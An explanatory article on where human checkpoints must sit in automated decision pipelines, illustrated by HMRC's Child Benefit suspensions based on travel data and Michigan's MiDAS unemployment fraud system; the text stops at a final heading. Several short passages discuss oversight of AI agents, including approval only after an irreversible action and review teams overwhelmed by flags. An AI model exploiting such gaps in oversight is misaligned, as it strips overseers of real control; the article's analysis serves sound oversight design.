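# Where in a decision process a person must be able to change the outcome, and why review at the end is often too late

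## Decision pipelines, checkpoints and the moment an outcome takes effect

Human oversight of automated systems means having people supervise software that scores, sorts or decides, with the authority to change what it does. Governments and companies rely on it where software helps decide matters such as benefit payments, job applications, loans and medical tests. They also use it for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while those systems are in use.

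Decisions of this kind usually go through a decision pipeline, an ordered series of steps, automated or human, that leads from input data to a consequence for someone. A checkpoint is a step at which a person can look at a case and change what happens next. Many organisations rely on final-stage review, which puts the checkpoint at the end, after earlier steps have selected, scored or acted on the case. How much good a person can do at that point depends on what has already happened to the case, which the usual assurance that "a human makes the final decision" does not describe.

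### A benefit claim, step by step

Suppose a woman receives housing benefit on the 28th of each month and pays her rent on the 1st. In May the benefits office checks its claimants against payroll records.

| Date | Step | What a person stepping in could still bring about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Payroll records arrive and a program matches them to claimants | Correct a wrong match, so that nothing further happens |
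| 4 May | The program scores each mismatch and lists the highest scores | Take a case off the list, or add one that the program passed over |
| 6 May | The program schedules a suspension for every case on the list and sends a letter | Cancel the suspension before the claimant loses any money |
| 28 May | The payment does not go out | Make an emergency payment before the rent is due |
| 1 June | The rent falls due | Back pay, but no longer rent paid on time |
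| 12 June | An officer opens the file | Back pay and an apology |

The right-hand column lists the open outcomes, meaning the results that a person at a given step can still bring about. Each row has fewer than the one before. The default, which is what happens to a case if nobody intervenes, changes only once, on 6 May, from the woman getting her money to her losing it. At that point, no member of staff has seen her name.

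The point of effect is the moment a decision or action starts to have consequences, here 28 May. The point of no return is the moment after which those consequences can no longer be fully undone, here 1 June. On 12 June the officer finds that the program had confused the claimant with another woman of the same name, so he restores the benefit and orders back pay. This completely reverses the decision on paper, but it doesn't undo the consequences of her late rent. She may have borrowed at high interest to cover it, or her landlord may have charged a fee or started to evict her.

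The gap between the two points varies. When software deletes a file that has no backup, they coincide. In the benefit case they are four days apart, and an emergency payment in those four days would have prevented most of the damage. A claimant with a month's savings would have had longer. The office usually cannot tell from its records whether a claimant has savings, so it does not know how long a mistake will stay harmless.

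The woman's case in the example is a false positive, meaning that it was wrongly flagged. A false negative is a case that the program should have flagged but did not, such as a claimant with undeclared earnings whose score fell just below the cut-off. The officer in June can correct false positives, at least partly, but he can do nothing about false negatives because they are not on his list. A person would have to look at the pipeline on 4 May or earlier to catch both.

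### Gates and veto windows

Much depends on what happens when the person at a checkpoint does nothing, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement on that basis. Engineers and lawyers have long described humans as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but different fields use these phrases for quite different arrangements. Baum and Laux define them by a causal test rather than a spatial picture. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, a role they call constitutive and compare to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default and the person can prevent, modify or override it, a role they call corrective and compare to a switch. If the switch works only for a limited period, the person has a veto window in which to stop a process that otherwise continues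 by itself.

The benefits office could require an officer's approval before a suspension takes effect, or it could let the suspension take effect unless an officer cancels it. If the officer is off sick, the rent money still goes out on 28 May under the first design but not under the second.

Both arrangements appear on an older scale of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale, which has ten levels ranked by how much the machine does alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made it part of a more general model. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". These levels are only one step apart, but Baum and Laux argue that the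 person's role changes in kind between them, from a gate to a switch. The benefit case supports their argument. A manager who went from level 5 to level 6 to save staff time could describe it as a small adjustment, yet the computer's suggestions on files that nobody reads would now be carried out instead of waiting for approval.

A gate is not automatically the safer design. Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so an officer who clicks "approve" on every suspension without reading the file is fully in the loop and protects no one. They conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto may give better protection than a perfunctory gate. British law tries to capture the same difference with its test of "meaningful human involvement", which asks whether a person had real influence over a decision or merely rubber-stamped it. (Whether a score can itself be the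 decision in law is a separate question, and the causal test does not answer it.)

Baum and Laux also sort corrective roles by timing. In the synchronous mode a person can still change the decision at hand. In the asynchronous mode someone reads logs or audits past cases and adjusts how the system will treat later ones. In the anticipatory mode someone sets limits before the system runs. For example, automatic emergency braking in a car acts too fast for the driver to correct, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

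Baum and Laux class oversight as synchronous if a person can intervene "before the token output becomes effective", the token output being the single decision in question. The test is the same for a live dashboard and a weekly review, and it doesn't depend on how much time has passed. If an office holds its decisions back until the weekly review is over, the review is synchronous "with latency". An officer can therefore be in time when reading the May list on the 20th, more than two weeks after the program drew it up, but too late when an alert arrives one second after the payment run has closed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls the period before the output takes effect the "critical window".

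To apply this rule, one has to say what the output is. Baum and Laux accept that the classification changes with the boundaries of the process. In their example, a self-driving car requires the driver's confirmation before changing lanes but selects its route automatically, so the driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. In the benefits office, the score takes effect on 4 May, when it determines which claimants go on a list, and the suspension takes effect on 28 May. An office therefore has to assess separately whether its checks come in time for each consequence.

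Appeals fit the scheme awkwardly. The officer who orders back pay on 12 June changes one past decision, whereas asynchronous review, as Baum and Laux use the term, aims to change future ones. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition that includes reversing faulty decisions. For the claimant, the broader definition is probably the better description, since late money is worth much more than no money, even though it still leaves her with the costs she incurred in June.

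### Four functions that software can take over

Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. In the benefits office, the payroll feed gathers the information, and the matching and scoring program analyses it. A rule to suspend every case above the cut-off determines what to do, and the payment system carries out the suspension.

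This division helps show how someone can have the authority to decide but little influence over the outcome. Suppose that, after complaints, the office gives the choice back to its officer and changes nothing else. The officer now chooses among cases that a program selected, using a match that nobody has verified. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and the officer's work has changed from investigating claimants' circumstances to reviewing the cases the program flagged. If the payment system also freezes the money as soon as a name goes on the list, the officer chooses only after the action that the choice was meant to control.

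In a pre-execution review, which falls between choosing and acting, a person examines a proposed action before the software carries it out. This is the usual form of human approval for AI agents. As with any late check, the reviewer relies on the earlier information gathering and analysis unless they go back and redo them.

### Three conditions for a working checkpoint

A checkpoint can be in the right place and still fail. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with causal power (the ability to make a relevant change), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Before anyone starts work in a pipeline, one can test whether it will give the overseer causal power, epistemic access and enough time.

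The right result must still be available when a person reviews the decision. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence a system. Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. A reviewer can also have real options that do not include the right one. An officer whose screen offers only "suspend" and "suspend and refer to fraud investigators" cannot make the correct decision if that is not to suspend. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for oversight published in 2026, Gaube, Langer and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*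 (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents. If an agent has already taken an irreversible action before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

The reviewer must also be able to see that the case needs a different result. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires that the relevant information be available and that the reviewer detect it and interpret it correctly. In the benefit case, the relevant information is that the two women have different dates of birth. The officer's screen may show a risk score but no dates. It may show both dates, but on separate pages that he has no reason to compare. Or he may notice the difference and take it for a typing error. Each failure needs a different fix, and better training would help only with the last two.

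The position of the checkpoint also affects what a reviewer can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives the example of a user who approves an agent's general plan and therefore cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The command may name the wrong folder even if the plan is sound.

Then there is time. The reviewer has to notice the problem, judge it and act on it before the point of effect:

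*time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time left until the point of effect*

On 6 May, the benefits office's program schedules the suspension to take effect 22 days later. If a file waits 9 days before an officer opens it, the claimant takes 14 days to find and send her payslips, and the payment system needs 2 days' notice of a cancellation, stopping the suspension takes 25 days, which is 3 days too long. The officer may spend only twenty minutes on the case, so asking him to work faster would achieve almost nothing. The office would instead have to open files sooner, accept another form of proof, or move the suspension to the end of June.

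Too little time can also weaken the other two conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that a person with a few seconds to respond to a warning may not learn enough to respond well, and that a split second is hardly enough time to use an override. Gaube and colleagues add that the delay between the first sign of trouble and the failure limits what timely intervention can do. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, applies the point to whole institutions, arguing that authority and accountability matter only while there is still time to change what happens next.

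Nuclear engineers have made this comparison a design rule. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the American standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* sets time requirements that a plant must meet before its safety analysis can rely on an operator's action. The criteria help determine whether an operator may perform a given safety action or the plant must automate it. Offices that process claims or applications seldom face such an explicit test, though they could use a calendar to run one.

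Even when all three conditions are met and a good correction is possible, the reviewer may not make it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is especially likely with reliable systems, since it is then rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. An officer who has found the program right on forty files in a row will probably read the forty-first less closely, even with both dates of birth in front of him.

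### Workload

Now suppose the office flags 600 cases a day and employs three reviewers, each with 420 working minutes. Together they have 1,260 minutes, or 2.1 minutes per case, and less if anyone takes a phone call or discusses a hard case with a colleague. If a proper review takes ten minutes, they can handle at most 126 cases a day, and the other 474 will not get a proper review.

What happens to those 474 cases depends on the kind of checkpoint. At a gate they wait, and after five such days the backlog is 2,370. This delay is harmless if the gate controls suspensions, but it hurts new claimants if the gate controls their first payments. At a veto window, the unread cases go ahead when the window closes. In practice, reviewers under pressure may avoid both results by spending two minutes on each file, and all 600 cases a day are then recorded as reviewed by a human.

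On a bad day, the time available for each case can also fall far below the average. If a faulty data feed triples the number of flags to 1,800, each case gets 42 seconds, on the very day when the flags are least trustworthy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises the same problem for the monitoring of AI agents, where a surge of flagged activity could overwhelm small review teams that cannot grow quickly. It proposes that companies measure how long their staff take to review and fix a flagged problem, so that longer delays warn them of overload. It also proposes that they report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without human review.

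An office can hire more reviewers or send them fewer cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of extreme risks from AI, accepts that people need not review every action, provided that automated checks and limits on what a system may do keep its consequential actions within bounds that people can assess. The benefits office could, for example, bar the program from suspending a payment for a mismatch below a certain sum. The more common remedy is triage, which sorts cases by urgency or risk to decide how much human attention each gets, if any. Triage lets the three reviewers spend ten minutes on each of the 126 files that seem to need it most. It also adds a step to the pipeline. If a program does the sorting, it determines which 474 claimants get the default, and someone can catch a file it wrongly set aside only if people also check a sample of those files.

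## Child Benefit in the United Kingdom: a check moved to after the payments stopped

Between August and October 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the United Kingdom's tax authority, stopped the Child Benefit of 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. More than half of them were still entitled to the money. In a pilot the year before, HMRC staff had checked employment records before stopping a payment, but in 2025 they stopped the payment first. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

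About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which cost £13.3 billion in 2024-25. At 2026-27 rates a family receives £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child, so a family with two children loses about £180 if payments stop for four weeks. Claimants generally have to live in the United Kingdom. HMRC checks this when they apply but may have no further contact with them until the child turns 16, so if a family emigrates without telling HMRC, the payments can continue for years. HMRC estimated that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million in 2024-25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit.

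### What the travel records could show

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, holds details that airlines collect from passengers before they travel. These records include people who missed or cancelled their flights. The government does not collect border control data on people leaving the country, and the Home Office's data-sharing system does not include its records of people entering. HMRC asked the Home Office to use the airline data to identify claimants who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The list could include people who had never left the country, or who had come back by ferry, by train, or by road from Ireland.

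*‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, a report by The Detail, a news site in Northern Ireland, describes a family who never boarded their plane because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The site's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a mother who flew from Belfast to Italy for a short break and returned through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her return because there are no passport checks on the land border.

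The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data could not determine residence on its own. HMRC's main second source was Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct income tax. A woman whose British employer was still paying her after her supposed departure had probably not emigrated. But PAYE records need interpreting, because they also include pensions from former employers, some international employers may keep staff abroad on a British payroll, and a company director's pay is weak evidence of where the director lives. PAYE also leaves out self-employed people.

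### The process in three versions

| Stage | Travel data | When staff checked PAYE | When payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, March to December 2024 | Flights, previous 12 months | Before opening an enquiry | As soon as HMRC opened an enquiry |
| First rollout, August to October 2025 | Flights, previous five years | At the end of the enquiry; from late October, on all open cases | As soon as HMRC opened an enquiry |
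| Second rollout, from March 2026 | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel trains | Before opening an enquiry | If the claimant had not replied within a month |

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Routine checks removed 79, including claimants who had died or no longer received the benefit. Experienced compliance staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 in PAYE and cleared 527, whose payments continued. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656, stopped their payments immediately and wrote to ask for evidence that they lived in the country.

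The first rollout still suspended payments immediately but moved the PAYE check to the end of the enquiry, when an officer would make the final decision on entitlement. Families now received a letter saying their benefit had stopped and asking for proof of residence within a month. The usual evidence was return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions instead of the earlier six-page one.

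In both versions, the decision took effect on the day HMRC opened the enquiry. The PAYE check moved from a few steps before that point to at least one letter and one reply after it.

In the second rollout, HMRC restored the early check and began suspending payments later in the process. It first sends claimants a letter and keeps paying them for at least a month while they answer. If they do not reply, HMRC suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides whether to end the claim.

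### Why the check moved

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people from its tax credits work, who had experience of compliance cases. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. HMRC thought that judging from PAYE records whether someone really had a job in the country was too complicated for inexperienced people to do at the start. In May 2025, a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to move the check.

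HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, gave a slightly different explanation in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a hearing that January. He said that the aim was to streamline the operation as it grew, and that those responsible had wrongly judged that the move would have no material effect. The two accounts are compatible. The workshop's decision makes sense if all that matters is whether HMRC reaches the right final decision, because the PAYE record is just as useful for that in November as in August. But this ignores what the family lives on in the meantime.

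HMRC's own assessment also left out the effect of going without the payment. Before the rollout, HMRC recognised that the scheme would catch some eligible people and predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for them, which describes the effort of finding bank statements fairly well.

HMRC could instead have waited for the experienced staff or opened only as many cases as it could check. It could also have used the simplified check that it trained the new staff to run in late October. By mid-November, that check had led HMRC to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically. Nothing in the National Audit Office's account suggests that the simplified check would have been impossible in August.

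HMRC also used the pilot results to support a process that differed from the one it had tested. It had found 61% of the pilot's enquiries to be ineligible, and it took this high rate as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately. But it calculated that rate after the PAYE check had removed 527 people from the list. A cross-government board that oversees data sharing recommended a wider rollout based on the pilot. HMRC did not tell the board about its planned changes before the final approval in July 2025, because it regarded them as internal matters outside the board's remit. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it has since introduced an annual check in which organisations must declare them.

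An internal audit in December 2025 found that no single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and that staff had moved the check without a formal risk assessment.

### A person decided each suspension

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making to open enquiries, suspend payments or end entitlement. Its staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance and considering other circumstances, such as a claimant's request for more time. This was a gate by Baum and Laux's causal test, because no payment stopped unless a person acted.

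Officers at this step could leave a payment in place, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because the procedure gave them a travel match and left the employment record, which HMRC already held, for later. An officer could follow the guidance carefully and still stop the benefit of someone whose employer had reported her wages the week before. A request for more time could hardly help either, because claimants learned of the enquiry from the same letter that told them their payments had stopped.

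Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that a travel match should only start an inquiry, not determine eligibility. HMRC kept to this in a narrow sense, because its staff looked at other evidence before ending anyone's entitlement. But the match was in practice enough to stop payments for the weeks or months before that decision.

### How many eligible families lost payments

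The figures below are the National Audit Office's, as of April 2026. The percentages are shares of the matches that HMRC investigated.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
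| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended | 1,411 | 14,156 |

In the first rollout, about 14,000 of the families whose payments HMRC suspended, or 59%, were eligible. The summary on the National Audit Office's website gives a lower number, "over 8000", which appears to leave out the 5,327 families whose payments HMRC suspended and then reinstated after the late PAYE check.

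The pilot was more accurate than the first rollout, but it still suspended 1,411 eligible people, or 39% of those whose payments it stopped. It suspended 63 eligible claimants for every 100 ineligible ones, compared with 157 in the first rollout.

The simplest estimate of how many families an early PAYE check would have spared is 5,327, the number the late check cleared. This could be too high, because HMRC described the late check as less robust than the pilot's and said it worked in the claimant's favour. A stricter check might have cleared fewer people, about 3,000 at the pilot's rate of 13%. The estimate could also be too low, because HMRC ran the late check only on enquiries still open at the end of October. By then it had already confirmed some claimants as eligible from their own evidence, and an early PAYE check might have cleared many of them before they lost anything. Tomlinson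 (2026) confirmed in *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that HMRC could not fully separate the people cleared by a PAYE check from those who had sent evidence themselves.

If the estimate of 5,327 is about right, an early check would have prevented 38% of the wrongful suspensions. HMRC would still have stopped the payments of more than 8,800 eligible families, nearly half of the 18,467 remaining cases. The timing of the check therefore explains a large part of the harm, but less than half.

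### Why the pilot and the rollout are hard to compare

Moving the check cannot explain why confirmed ineligible claims fell from 54% of matches in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Both percentages count everyone HMRC investigated, including those cleared through PAYE, so the order of the steps does not affect them. The fall must come from a change in who was on the list or in how HMRC judged them.

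The list had changed because the Home Office now searched five years of travel instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer window is more likely to include a faulty record, and it also covers families who lived abroad for a time and have since returned. Some of the claims were for children born after the supposed absence. The Detail reported that one father had his benefit stopped in October 2025 over a five-day holiday in Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow.

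HMRC had also changed its standard of proof. Once the problems became clear, it let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents. HMRC thinks this explains the lower rate of ineligible claims, and the National Audit Office agrees that the change probably made eligibility easier to confirm. Some of the 14,156 may therefore have been abroad after all.

HMRC may also make errors in the other direction, since it ends payments to people who do not respond. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that 5,600 enquiries were still open because the claimants had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Most probably had, but a family that had moved to another town or had not understood the letter would not have answered either.

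HMRC took months to reach a stable count of eligible claimants. It first reported 3,673 by the end of October 2025. In January Marks gave 17,048, or 71%, which he corrected in March to around 13,700. In a September letter to the committee, Marks (2026) put the number at about 14,400, with about 9,300 claimants ineligible and some 100 cases still open at the end of July. Later appeals may change the count slightly, but "about 14,000" is a safe description.

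### How long it took to notice and to repair

Without the PAYE check at the start of the process, HMRC relied largely on claimants to find its mistakes. It tracked how many cases turned out to be ineligible and how much money it saved, but it had no direct measure of the scheme's effect on eligible people. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, but calls from claimants under enquiry rose from 403 in the week beginning 22 September to 1,131 the following week.

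HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, but it didn't stop opening enquiries until the end of the month. According to the National Audit Office's weekly figures, it opened about 9,800 enquiries in the weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, roughly two-fifths of the whole rollout. Because claimants did not call as soon as their payments were suspended, HMRC was expanding the scheme based on results from several weeks earlier, when it was much smaller.

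The pilot was too small to reveal one of the worst faults. Athow estimated that it had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to show that people were returning through Dublin. The first rollout included 826, and Marks reports that 744 of those claimants, or 90%, were eligible. An officer who knew the region might have questioned such a match immediately, but nobody in the process had a reason to group the cases by place before suspending them.

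HMRC corrected most families' cases fairly quickly. By mid-November it had completed 76% of the 14,156 enquiries that eventually found the family eligible, and by the end of December it had completed 93%, so about 3,400 families were still waiting in mid-November and about 1,000 at the new year. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume.

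HMRC backdated the payments, so eligible families eventually got all the benefit they were owed. As of April 2026, it had also paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC cites this low sum as a sign that the effect on claimants was limited. The sum is weak evidence of that, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything, and many people with a modest loss would not have thought a claim worth the trouble.

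### Checking earlier and suspending later

HMRC made two fixes that protect different people, though people often discuss them as one. It put the PAYE check back before the enquiry, and it gave claimants a month's notice before suspending payments.

An early check protects a family without the family having to do anything, so it works even if the letter would have gone to an old address. It also saves HMRC the cost of an enquiry. But it can only clear people who appear in the records that staff consult. The late check cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible claimants, and the rest had to prove their eligibility another way. The Detail reports that most cases involve self-employed people and people on benefits, whom a PAYE check does not cover.

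Notice could have protected nearly all of the 14,156, whether or not they had an employer, as long as they received the letter and answered it in time. But claimants would still have to gather the evidence themselves, within a month. Advice organisations told HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive. If a letter takes two weeks and the bank takes another two to supply statements, the claimant has no time left to reply. HMRC has made the deadline easier to meet by asking for two kinds of evidence instead of four and, since April 2026, by accepting documents online. Notice is still a weaker protection than the hearing that American law requires before some benefits stop.

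The argument against giving notice is that HMRC keeps paying people who have left the country. One more month of benefit for all 9,010 ineligible claimants in the first rollout would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. HMRC might have recovered some of that later, although collecting debts from people abroad is difficult.

HMRC estimates its gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, so the month's notice would have cost about 2 or 3% of that. The savings come to more than £6,000 per ineligible claim, or over four years of benefit for one child. Evidently, most of the savings come from finding ineligible claims, and much less from stopping them a month sooner.

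HMRC has a good case for the scheme itself. The pilot suggested a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, where the Treasury usually expects at least £3 from work against fraud and error. The obvious alternative, asking all claimants to confirm their eligibility regularly, would put a smaller burden on each family but would affect millions of them. Inaction is also expensive. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) records another £270 million of fraud and error in Child Benefit that year, enough to contribute to a qualified audit opinion on HMRC's accounts. But none of this required HMRC to suspend payments before checking. HMRC told the auditors that it suspended payments immediately in similar small-scale schemes, and it seems to have kept that practice when this scheme grew.

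### The second rollout and the response in Parliament

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, while a separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC added ferry and rail records to the travel data and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Staff also began removing cases where the child was born after the absence. By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650.

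Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and takes this as a sign that the scheme still finds many wrong claims. The comparison overstates the improvement because the 39% includes thousands of people whom the restored PAYE check would now remove before an enquiry. Without the 5,327 people whom the late check cleared, the first rollout's rate was also about half. On these numbers, an enquiry is roughly as likely as before to involve an eligible family that PAYE cannot clear.

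The share of closed cases found ineligible may still rise, because ineligible cases take longer to close. In the first rollout, that share rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% at the end of February. The 650 early closures in the second rollout may overrepresent eligible people for the same reason.

The bigger change for an eligible family is that an enquiry alone no longer stops the benefit. Marks's letter does not give the number of eligible claimants who missed the first deadline and lost payments anyway, which would show how well the month's notice works. HMRC changed the data, checks, forms and timing together, so even a good result would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

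At the January hearing, Marks apologised and said HMRC should not have removed the check. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) announced a further inquiry into how government can manage the risks of new anti-fraud methods, with written evidence due by 3 July. The question also matters outside HMRC because the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most other benefits, is considering how it could use the same travel data.

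HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years it forecast in 2024. To limit the shortfall, Marks proposes to lengthen the period of travel that the Home Office searches, the same kind of change that went unnoticed in 2025. He promises safeguards this time, including one against enquiries into absences that predate the claim. A longer search would still include more families who have gone abroad and returned, and staff would have to recognise them before the first deadline passes.

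## Unemployment fraud in Michigan: penalties first, hearing later

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency often demanded repayment of benefits it had paid years earlier, whereas HMRC stopped payments that families were still receiving. The Michigan agency also added penalties of up to four times the sum. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), made at least 40,000 fraud findings without any staff involvement. The agency later reversed 85% of these, along with 44% of the findings in which an investigator had taken part.

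### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

| Step | What happened | The claimant's chance to be heard |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | MiDAS found a mismatch between wages and benefits, or a former employer objected to the claim | None |
| Questionnaire | MiDAS sent a form to the claimant's last known address or online account | 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, without knowing the grounds for suspicion |
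| Finding | Silence, or one of three answers, led to a finding of fraud, a penalty and the loss of eligibility | None beyond the questionnaire |
| Notices | MiDAS sent three letters about the finding and the debt | 30 days to protest, then several levels of appeal |
| Collection | The agency intercepted tax refunds, then garnished wages | A late appeal for good cause, which the notices did not mention |

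MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor programmed. The most detailed account of them is *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Benefits depended on what a person earned each week, but employers reported wages by the quarter, so MiDAS spread each quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Batchelder, dissenting in the 2023 appeals ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, gives the example of a woman who draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would credit her with $100 in every week of the quarter, making her truthful January claim look false.

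In the questionnaire, the agency told claimants that their eligibility was in question but not why. It asked whether they had intentionally given false information, but answering "no" did not affect the result. It then asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits and offered eight answers, none of which meant that they had met the conditions. "I needed the money" led to a fraud finding, as did two answers blaming someone else for the claim. Four others led to repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

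If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. According to Batchelder, the US Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings came about this way. The agency had told people on its older form that not replying would count as fraud, but on the new form it said only that it would decide based on "available information".

Failing to answer a questionnaire is evidence of fraud only if people who cheated are less likely to answer than people who did not. Honest people had plenty of reasons not to answer. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so many questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had not needed since finding work. A missing reply is hardly evidence of what someone intended when filling in a form years before, though it may be evidence that a family has moved abroad, as HMRC assumed.

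The penalty was two or four times the overpayment, depending on how much had been overpaid, and interest was 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had received benefits for less than six months in 2013, owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy.

People accused of fraud had 30 days to block the penalty by protesting, but they had to know about this period and the agency had to act on the protest. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes a man who protested in time but still had his money taken. The agency told Grant Bauserman on 3 December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested online, and the agency forwarded his case for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back. The agency intercepted his tax refund on 16 June 2015. It later reviewed what he had submitted,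 declared its findings void on 30 September and returned the money.

Staff at the collection stage could change very little. Debra Singleton, who managed the unit that collected overpayments, testified that she had no power to stop a collection, according to the district court's later ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (March 2021). Her unit told callers who disputed a finding to hang up and call customer service. It could agree to a payment plan before garnishing a claimant's wages, but she could not negotiate whether she owed the debt.

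### What the state's reviews found

The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from this period that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives the final results. Software alone had made 40,195 of the findings, and the agency reversed 85% of these. In the other 22,589 cases, an investigator had handled the case after the software opened it, and the agency reversed 44%. These figures exclude another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, that had already gone through appeals.

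The 85% error rate for MiDAS is better than the 93% given in many accounts because it is based on nearly twice as many cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported the 93% figure from a state review that had by then covered 22,427 cases. The claimants' lawsuit attributed that figure to a report by the state's Auditor General, but their lawyer later conceded that the state had never produced such a report.

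In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so neither rate measures the share of people whose benefits had been correct. Intent determined the size of the debt. Someone overpaid by $1,000 owed $1,000 if it was an honest mistake and $5,000 plus interest if it was fraud.

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. Claimants who chose "Other" left the automatic process, so the investigators probably saw more people who had explained themselves. Even so, investigators had worked on about 9,900 fraud findings (44% of 22,589) that the agency could not defend two years later.

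This is partly because staff applied the same logic trees as the software. The district court found that the rules required a fraud finding whenever a claimant failed to answer, whether staff or software made the decision. Michelle Davison's file shows employees' names beside every step but one. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She then phoned with a new address, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and 17 days later the agency found that she had committed fraud.

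Staff also relied on the averaged wages. The agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that, in an interim count of 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, it had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72% of those it reversed. An investigator who accepted the weekly figures was judging whether a claimant had lied about earnings the claimant might never have had.

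The state's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested a different design, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would make it. But examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software, which would have given them a reason to accept its recommendations even though the decision was formally theirs. CSG had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

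### Goldberg, Mathews and the timing of a hearing

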